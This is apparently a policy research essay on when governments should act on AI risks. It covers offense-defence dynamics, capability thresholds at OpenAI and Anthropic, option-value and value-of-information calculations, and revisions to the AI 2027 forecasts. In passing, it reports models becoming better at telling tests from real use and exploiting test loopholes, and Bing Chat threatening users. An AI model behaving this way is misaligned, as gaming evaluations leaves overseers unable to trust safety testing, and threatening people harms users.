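Protective research can also help attackers, since a tool that finds software flaws is useful to both sides. Karnofsky thinks that advanced hacking ability might help defenders at least as much as attackers, but not necessarily in the short run. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence (2024)* argues that attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting one weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending a whole system. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* points out that attackers can watch developers write a patch for open-source software and may build an attack before most users can install the patch.

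Installing a defence can take so long that inventing it before the attack makes little difference. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* notes that critical infrastructure can go without patches for years or decades because operators cannot interrupt the system, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations (2017)* adds that society must also decide in time to activate a defence, and may need a different one for each attack. In its extreme example, a million possible attacks that each take a year to counter would leave some danger for a million years.

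Defenders may not be able to win in every field. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities (2023)* gives the example of a very capable protein model that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to be good enough in all relevant fields. If defence independently had an 80% chance of coming first in each of five fields, it would have a 33% chance of coming first in all five.

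These objections are strongest against the hope that better defensive technology will make powerful AI safe for everyone to use. They are weaker against particular protections that give attackers little help, such as secure buildings for model weights or DNA synthesis screening. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading technologies widely if they favour defence and restricting those that favour catastrophic attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests public investment in tools that let outside suppliers patch software faster for organisations that are slow to update it. This would shorten the step that most often delays a defence.

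#### Uneven abilities and different developers

Planners may also struggle to tell which threshold was crossed first, because a single threshold can require several abilities that arrive at different times. OpenAI compared Astra with experts on four tests linked to High biological capability. Astra scored 56% on virology troubleshooting, where the benchmark was 31%, but 41% on correcting published laboratory procedures, where the benchmark was 54%. An evaluator who relied on the first test would date the crossing earlier than one who relied on the second, and the two could disagree about whether the biology or hacking threshold came first. OpenAI treated Astra as High because its scores, adjusted for refusals, exceeded the benchmark on three of the four tests.

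Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met because of the pace of progress, although it had judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below the ability of its human researchers. A safeguard timed for the full replacement of researchers would have come too late to address the acceleration in progress.

Developers can also cross thresholds in different orders. Anthropic has announced dramatic acceleration from automated research but has no formal hacking threshold, while OpenAI reached its Critical threshold for hacking before it reached the lower High threshold for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI launched two models on the same day and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol below High.

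An attacker needs only one developer whose security comes too late. If the leading company reaches SL5 before it automates research but a rival automates research first, a state can steal the rival's model. Funders who want to change which threshold comes first should therefore favour protections that many developers can adopt, such as chips with built-in security features, over projects that protect a single company.

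## Whether uncertainty about dates justifies waiting

Protecting against a danger before it arrives costs money now, and officials can always answer that nobody knows when it will come. This uncertainty is sometimes a good reason to wait. A government gains by waiting if it will learn something useful while there is still time to start, and if a mistaken measure would be hard to undo. But waiting is harmful if the decisive evidence will arrive only when the capability threshold is crossed, or if the damage from the danger would be hard to undo.

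### The case for waiting

Evidence about AI can improve, so waiting may lead to a better decision. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues (2024) argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of risk before they adopt "highly committal policy". They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. In the meantime, they wanted experts to draw up a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. This is close to an if-then commitment, so they would postpone the measures but start planning now.

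Early rules may also fit the wrong technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expects AI to spread gradually through the economy and argues that regulation can lock in categories too soon. For example, a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that decides claims. Licences for powerful AI would leave fewer companies in the market. Many applications would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws, just as many computers running Microsoft Windows were once vulnerable to the same worms.

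Narayanan and Kapoor don't think probabilities can settle whether to wait. AI forecasters have neither a record of similar events, as motor insurers do, nor a precise model, as poker players do. Their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls for stronger justification when a rule acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. It gives the example of encryption software, which the US government once restricted because criminals might use it. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released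 encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Money spent on preparing for AI could also be spent on other things. If a government's money earns 4% a year above inflation, postponing a $300 million purchase for five years saves about $53 million in today's terms, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules could cripple defensive uses of today's AI. Officials may give these drawbacks of acting early too little weight, because the public would notice a disaster and know whom to blame. However, some early spending, such as on expert staff, is useful no matter when more capable AI arrives.

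### The case against waiting

Ord describes two errors officials make when they hear how uncertain the dates are. One is to pick whichever credible date they prefer, and the other is to wait for the uncertainty to end. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until the events are already happening, when only blunt and hurried responses remain. So an official who waits has, in effect, chosen one of those responses. At Anthropic, the uncertainty lasted for months after a threshold may have been crossed in July.

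Ord's argument is about uncertainty over dates, and a government can resolve other uncertainties sooner. A trial can show within months whether a classifier works or what a reporting rule costs. Waiting for the result of a particular trial is much easier to defend than waiting for forecasters to agree about dates.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. They have to weigh the benefits and risks of new AI without much scientific evidence, but waiting for more could leave society unprepared, or even "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advance suddenly. If-then commitments may reduce this dilemma, as may rules requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

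In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restate the dilemma and give a reason to doubt that the evidence will steadily improve. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Evaluators could therefore know less about the dangerous abilities of next year's models than about those of today's.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is biased because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies decide what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A clean record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect warnings before it exploded in 1986.

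Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse uncertainty, but it is less useful for deciding what to do when the uncertainty is real. The evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was already strong in 1965, when a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Tobacco and fossil fuels also both proved harmful, and a fair comparison would include predicted dangers that never appeared.

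Forecasts of advanced AI have also moved earlier. Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, wrote that "long" timelines had become "crazy short". Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while those with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. Ignoring the problem made sense for the second group. According to Ord's summary of the essay, many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. That is plenty of time for a six-month measure, but it leaves much less room to build a new research field or negotiate a treaty.

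A commenter replied that timelines had shortened mainly in technology circles. The commenter had recently heard a room of computational physicists laugh when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. Officials will hear both shorter and longer timelines, and they can safely wait a long time only if they are almost certain that the longer ones are right.

### What the economics of irreversible choices adds

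In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about whether to develop a natural area. A government that preserves a valley can still dam it later, but one that floods it cannot get it back. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same reasoning for companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, showing that a profitable investment can still be worth delaying. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year, which sells for $200. Next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $600 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, because the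 company never ends up with a factory that loses money.

The same comparison works for a protective measure. Let p be the chance that the measure turns out to be right, and K the part of its cost that the government could not recover if it turned out to be wrong. Let r be the chance that evidence settles the question during the wait, and d the expected loss from the delay if the measure was right. Waiting saves K when the evidence arrives and shows that the measure is wrong, but loses d when the measure was right all along. It pays if

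r(1 − p)K > pd.

This assumes that the measure is worth taking on present evidence, and that the government will go ahead if nothing new turns up. Only evidence that arrives before the last useful start date counts towards r. If only crossing the threshold would settle the question, r is zero and waiting cannot help, which is the second of Ord's errors in mathematical form.

#### A licensing law that should wait

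Suppose a government could immediately require licences for advanced models. There is a 50% chance that the law is well designed, in which case it would prevent a $10 billion loss from a model crossing the capability threshold. If it is badly designed, it would cause $2 billion of unrecoverable losses in abandoned products and companies that never started. A one-year trial with a few volunteer developers has an 80% chance of showing whether the design works.

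The trial saves an expected 0.8 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $800 million. The chance of crossing the threshold during the year is about 10% on Kokotajlo's forecast and 3% on Ord's, so the expected loss from waiting is about $500 million and $150 million respectively. On either forecast, the government should run the trial first.

The decision-maker should not simply wait. If a year without a trial has only a 20% chance of settling the question, the expected saving from waiting falls to $200 million. This is less than the expected loss under Kokotajlo's forecast and barely more than the expected loss under Ord's. A three-year trial would also be too slow under Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives about a 40% chance that the threshold will be crossed in that time.

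*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, similarly distinguishes waiting from running a limited pilot. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A limited pilot costs something, but the company learns this and can still decide against full adoption. The study also cites a warning that waiting creates a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later and a limited potential loss. A government without the legal powers or staff to act next year therefore doesn't keep its options open by waiting.

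#### A secure site that should not

Now suppose the government is considering a secure site for model weights that takes three years to build. It would cost $300 million, half of which the government could recover by selling the building and equipment. There is again a 50% chance that the site will prove necessary. If it does, it would prevent a $10 billion loss, provided it opened before AI capabilities crossed the threshold.

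Waiting a year moves the opening from the end of 2029 to the end of 2030. The chance that the threshold is crossed during that year is about 10% on Kokotajlo's forecast and 5% on Ord's, so the expected cost of the delay is $500 million or $250 million. Even if the government were certain to learn during that year whether the site was necessary, waiting would save only $75 million, half of the unrecoverable $150 million. The government should start now under either forecast.

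These results partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities. Rearranging the formula shows that waiting pays only if

p < rK / (rK + d).

For the site, even if a year's wait would bring perfect evidence, the limit is 13% under Kokotajlo's forecast and 23% under Ord's. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 30% or 80% can still agree to build, because both chances exceed these limits. The objection still holds if some of them think the chance is 1%, or if nobody can estimate the loss.

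### Gathering information, building capacity and restricting activity

The arguments for waiting apply with very different force to different kinds of measure.

| Type of measure | Examples | What is hard to undo | What a government could learn by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Incident reports, registers of models, outside risk assessments | Very little beyond the paperwork | Little, because the measure itself produces the evidence |
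| Building capacity | Expert staff, testing laboratories, secure sites | Part of the cost, since people and equipment have other uses | Which skills and equipment it will need |
| Restricting activity | Licences, bans on release, limits on training | Lost products, research and competition | Potentially a lot, if it runs trials |

#### Information

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, from registering models to protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that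 the EU had fully adopted nine of these, while the UK and the US federal government had each adopted one, a national AI institute.

Waiting may even reduce the evidence. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Unless the law requires records, a company that worries about lawsuits has a reason not to keep them.

Developers may object that reporting is a burden and could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded people to adopt them. This is a good answer for large companies, but small ones could find 15 sets of paperwork expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies", so the leading sceptics and their critics largely agree on this point.

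#### Capacity

Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend delaying efforts to build capacity either. Instead of restrictions, they propose resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They describe more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and better defences as "no regret" policies that would help even if their view of AI is wrong. They favour resilience because AI's effects are hard to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that institutions will have to react nimbly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

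Resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay calls for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of DNA orders. They acknowledge that the US government has done little of this, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. An official can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly. Anyone who opposes restrictions because they think resilience would work better therefore has a strong reason to start on resilience now.

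Waiting can still make sense for the parts of a measure that go out of date. A government could recruit and train evaluators this year but order most of their computers later, when it knows which models they will have to test.

#### Restrictions

The case for waiting is strongest for restrictions, but restricting the release of an open-weight model is an important exception. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall every copy, whereas a developer that delays a release can still release the model a month later. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours a short delay if tests in that month could reveal a serious danger.

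Kapoor and Narayanan think delaying a model's release achieves little, because publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months". They accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. A few months would be enough to activate the Security Level 5 rules if the parts that take longest to prepare were already in place.

Regulators can also choose a policy between a ban and no restriction. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by using it more widely and by letting time pass. Wider use may prove irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. In the model, a regulator who does not know how the company learns gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the company may expand. For AI, this could mean letting a developer double a model's users each month if no serious problem appears. Such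 a cap would do little about a danger that needs only one user, such as a terrorist seeking help with a weapon.

### Decisions that cited uncertainty

California has used uncertainty as a reason both to delay and to act. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, the state's first bill on advanced AI, partly because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", as Casper and colleagues recount. But he also said the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

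Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), discussed the evidence dilemma. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. California began gathering information through the law's reporting requirements and left stricter rules for later.

This was a reasonable order, but it doesn't fully justify the year's delay. Transformer points out that SB 1047 would have made companies write safety commitments and follow them, without dictating their content. Much of the bill was thus closer to a process rule than a ban, and lack of evidence was a weak reason to postpone that part. Transformer favoured passing a general framework immediately and settling the details once people knew more, because a legislature that waits for a dangerous capability to appear might need another two years to respond.

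AI companies have also treated uncertainty as a reason to act. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The choice was fairly easy to justify despite the weak evidence, because a company can loosen or remove a safeguard such as a classifier if better tests show that it is unnecessary, but nobody can undo a biological attack.

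In climate policy, both the spending and the damage can be hard to reverse. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". People have since released more than half of all carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels, and much of it will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook, explains that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. It reports that in realistic models the irreversible damage usually matters more, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon.

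Researchers can learn about AI quickly, but its capabilities also change quickly, so neither case fits it exactly. Only seven months passed between AI's first success on AISI's small simulated network and its success on the hardest one. A one-year study could therefore finish too late, even if it is fast by the standards of climate science.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments strengthened it to require a complete phase-out. They could act early partly because industry was already developing substitutes, which limited the harm if the restrictions proved unnecessary. Substitutes for widely used AI systems would likewise limit the harm from unnecessary restrictions on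 AI.

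## When a more precise date would change the decision

Several of the decisions covered so far come out the same under Kokotajlo's forecast and Ord's, although the medians are eight years apart. Others depend on a difference of a year or two. A planner who can tell the two kinds of decision apart knows when to pay for better forecasting and when to stop arguing about dates. Planners can do this by estimating the value of information, which is how much better they can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it.

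### Calculating what a date is worth

Let B(a, T) be the net benefit of action a if the crossing comes at date T. A planner who has to choose now picks the action with the best average over all the possible dates. A planner who could learn T first would pick the best action for that date. The value of perfect information is the difference between the two expected results:

V = E[maxₐ B(a, T)] − maxₐ E[B(a, T)]

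V cannot be negative, because the planner is free to ignore the information. It is also a ceiling, since no real forecast is perfect.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to found a testing laboratory now, in five years or never. Founding it now is worth $900 million if the crossing comes in 2029, $700 million if it comes in 2035 and $400 million if it comes in 2045. Founding it later is worth less for all three dates, because a laboratory founded now can test today's models in the meantime. If the three dates are equally likely, founding it now is worth $667 million on average. A government that knew the date would still found the laboratory now and expect the same $667 million, so V is zero even though the date affects how much good the laboratory does.

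A measure's last useful start date is the crossing date minus the lead time. Dating the crossing more precisely can be very valuable when that start date has already passed for some credible crossing dates but not for others. Suppose the government has $300 million to spend at the end of 2026. It could build a secure site, which would open at the end of 2029 and prevent a $2 billion loss from any later crossing, but not from an earlier one. Or it could buy an emergency package of contractors and rented equipment, which would prevent the same loss from a crossing before 2030 but be out of date afterwards.

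Kokotajlo's running forecast, which he has since revised, gives about a 40% chance of a crossing before 2030. On that forecast, the site would prevent an expected $1.2 billion of losses and the package would prevent $800 million, so the government should build the site. If the government knew the date, it would always choose correctly and prevent $2 billion, so V is $800 million, more than twice the budget. Ord's forecast gives only about a 10% chance before 2030, which reduces V to $200 million. In this example, knowing the date is worth most to a planner who thinks the two periods are equally likely.

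Advice from real forecasters is worth less than this, and sometimes nothing. Suppose a forecaster can say only whether the crossing will come before 2030, and is right 80% of the time whether it does or not. On Kokotajlo's running forecast, that advice is worth $400 million. On Ord's it is worthless, because a government that hears "before 2030" should still put the chance of a crossing by then at only 31%, and build the site anyway. The advice helps only if the forecaster is right more often than the government would be by always betting on the more likely period.

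A larger budget can also make the date less valuable. With $600 million, the government could buy both measures and be protected in either period. Knowing the date would then save it only the $300 million cost of the unneeded measure.

### A practical test

The same reasoning works without a full calculation:

1. List the credible dates, for example from the forecast's 10th percentile to its 90th.
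2. Write down the best action for each date, including waiting.
3. Find the dates at which the best action changes.
4. Seek better evidence only about which side of those dates the crossing will fall on, and only if the evidence can arrive before the decision is due.

A decision can depend on a much narrower question than the exact date. In the earlier choice between emergency rules, a testing institute and a training programme, the rules were best for a crossing in 2028, and the training programme was best for both 2035 and 2050. Knowing the exact date would be worth about $2 billion on Kokotajlo's running forecast and $0.8 billion on Ord's. Knowing only whether the crossing will come before 2029 would be worth just as much. Settling whether it will come in 2035 or 2050 would be worth nothing, because the training programme is the best choice for both.

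The fourth step rules out much of the rest. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, whether another year of data would narrow its forecast of when coding will be automated. The group replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress looks slow, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

Here is how the test sorts some common decisions:

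| Decision | Where the best action changes | Value of a more precise date |
|---|---|---|
| Facility construction | Around the opening date, and again for dates so late that building can wait | High if credible dates fall on both sides; otherwise low |
| One-off emergency spending | When the money or equipment would run out, often within a year or two | High |
| Costly pause | Within months of the crossing | High, unless a trigger can replace the date |
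| Research agenda | When today's AI techniques give way to others | Moderate |
| Training and careers | At the date when the training pays for itself | High for one person, lower for a funder |
| Standing institutions | Usually nowhere | Close to zero |

A more precise date could reverse a career choice. *Timelines to what?* considers a two-year degree that raises a person's yearly impact by 40%. If advanced AI arrives in N years, going straight to work gives N years of impact, while taking the degree first gives the equivalent of 1.4(N − 2). The degree is the better choice only if N is more than 7. For someone enrolling in January 2027, the break-even date is therefore the end of 2033, which falls between Kokotajlo's running median and Ord's. A funder needs a precise date less than an individual does, because it can support some people in jobs and others in degrees.

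A research agenda is harder to hedge than a degree. Levin notes that researchers whose work is aimed at late dates have to guess what AI development will look like by then, whereas a graduate can adapt.

The politics of a pause also depend on timing. Some people worry that calling for a pause too early will use up support that campaigners need later, when AI is improving fastest. Others reply that political success tends to increase influence, and that the public needs time to get used to the idea. If the second group is right, campaigners can start now whatever the threshold date, though the best time for the pause itself still depends on that date.

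### The dispute over whether timelines matter

Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They were commenting on Kokotajlo's earlier shift in forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and meant that both dates are far earlier than the forecasts of 2050 or later that were common five years before. They are right for a testing institute. But a site that takes three years to build, if ordered at the end of 2026, would be ready for a crossing in 2030 and about two years late for one in 2027. The difference also affects their own advice, because they warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not mature in time on the shortest forecasts, in which case they would put quick actions first.

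Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued more broadly in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that most necessary actions, such as better risk assessment and getting competent people into government, are the same for any reasonable range of dates. He wrote that he and his colleagues had confidently expected AI to get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022. It did, but knowing this in advance "didn't help us prepare *that* much", because people still had to examine each system as it appeared, and some of the risks were impossible to foresee.

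Brundage made an exception for extremes, such as one year versus 100 years. That concession is much larger now than it was in 2022, because Ord's 80% interval runs from three to 100 years and some forecasters expect a threshold to be crossed within a year. Brundage also said that realistic examples of dates leading to substantially different policies would change his mind. The choice between a three-year site and an emergency package is such an example.

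Some campaigners for a pause argue that people already know enough to act because the risk is too high and too close, and that a good plan wouldn't change with every new forecast. They have seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 for faster but worse ones, as if work finished after the median forecast date had no value. This is a fair criticism of how people use forecasts, but it doesn't show that dates are irrelevant, since even campaigners have to decide which politicians to approach and how quickly to spend their money.

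*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to a critic of the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that even rough evidence about when AGI will arrive can justify a change of plan. It concedes many of the scenario's technical faults but doubts that plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" exist in AI governance, or that they would be any good. The politically feasible options over two to five years differ radically from those over two to five decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might enter state-level policy or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 might build expertise in industry or at a federal institution. A compromise between these plans could be poor in both cases. The reply accepts that overreacting to early dates might turn out to do more harm than underreacting.

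Countries' relative positions may change as well. In its comparison of early and late arrival, Forethought treats China and the United States as about equally likely to lead if full automation of AI research comes as late as the end of 2045. In that case, a policy that works through American companies would affect much less of frontier AI development. These arguments are stronger for individuals and small organisations than for governments, which can often prepare for more than one date.

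#### The November revision

The most urgent case comes from the *AI 2027* team. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

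METR's findings at Anthropic overturned that forecast within three months. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance that, in November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as those findings implied. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, the threshold in Kokotajlo's running forecast. If the first forecast is right, they write, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

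The revision changes some of the earlier decisions but not all. Before it, a six-month measure could wait if exposure was nine times as bad as early readiness, because the chance of a crossing within six months was about 5%, below the 10% limit. If the new probability builds up at a steady rate through 2027, that chance is roughly 20–40%, and the measure should start now. If most of the probability falls late in the year, the measure could still wait a few months. The government choosing between the secure site and the emergency package should probably switch to the package. The testing laboratory goes ahead as before.

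More precision within the new forecast would add little. The team's methods give central dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. A measure that takes six months to prepare, if begun now, would be ready by all but the earliest of these dates, and one that takes three years would not be ready by any of them.

### What else is worth learning

A one-year error in the lead time shifts the start date as much as a one-year error in the crossing date, and it is usually much easier to correct. In the earlier data-centre example, finding a site that already had power brought the opening forward by a year. A planner can learn whether a site has power by asking a power company, but no one can look up a crossing date.

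An early sign can replace a date if it appears at least one lead time before the crossing. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several imperfect indicators at once, including the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, scores on private tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. Annual reviews would be too slow if advanced AI arrives in the late 2020s. The most informative indicator is probably how much AI speeds up AI research, but the companies hold the best data, and each may hesitate to publish its own while competitors do not. Such data can be valuable. The *AI 2027* team names the report that came from METR's access to Anthropic as the biggest of many influences on its November revision.

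The speed of progress after a crossing can matter as much as the date. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects automated research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, and another that expects bottlenecks to leave a decade or more between automated research and superintelligence. In the second case, a safeguard that arrives a year late may still provide most of its benefit, so the cost of exposure in the readiness-date formula is lower. Learning how fast AI improves after the crossing could therefore move the readiness date based on Ord's forecast from about 2029 to 2038, even if the forecast stays the same.

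Planners also need to know what their own actions would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a different level of investment or a diplomatic agreement would change the date.

### The costs of naming a year

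A named year makes a forecast easier to discuss and to check. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that a concrete scenario gives other people something to dispute and feels more urgent than an abstract argument. A concrete scenario also lets forecasters check their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

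Readers can easily take the year in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) for a firm prediction. According to Lifland, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but changing the year throughout the scenario would have taken a lot of work. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Two months later they published a correction of news stories about their revised dates (Longterm Wiki, *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*).

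Naming the most likely year is particularly risky. In Kokotajlo's running forecast that year was 2028, with a 73% chance that it would end without a crossing. Ord expects that when 2027 passes, many people will dismiss both the scenario's authors and the wider community that worries about AI. People are less likely to misquote a forecast that gives a 1 in 5 chance within five years and an even chance by 2038, but they are also less likely to remember it.

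Naming a late year also has drawbacks. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. An official who had relaxed when the *AI 2027* team moved its dates later would have had to reverse course in November 2026.

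Forecasts can also change the race they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around it, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. An early date for superhuman AI could work the same way if it persuades investors and rival governments to hurry without convincing them that the danger is real.

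A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. The *AI 2027* team assumes in its new forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments heed the forecast and arrange a pause, the threshold may not be crossed by the end of 2027, and critics could call the prediction a failure even though the warning worked. Forecasters can reduce that risk by stating the assumption whenever they give the date.
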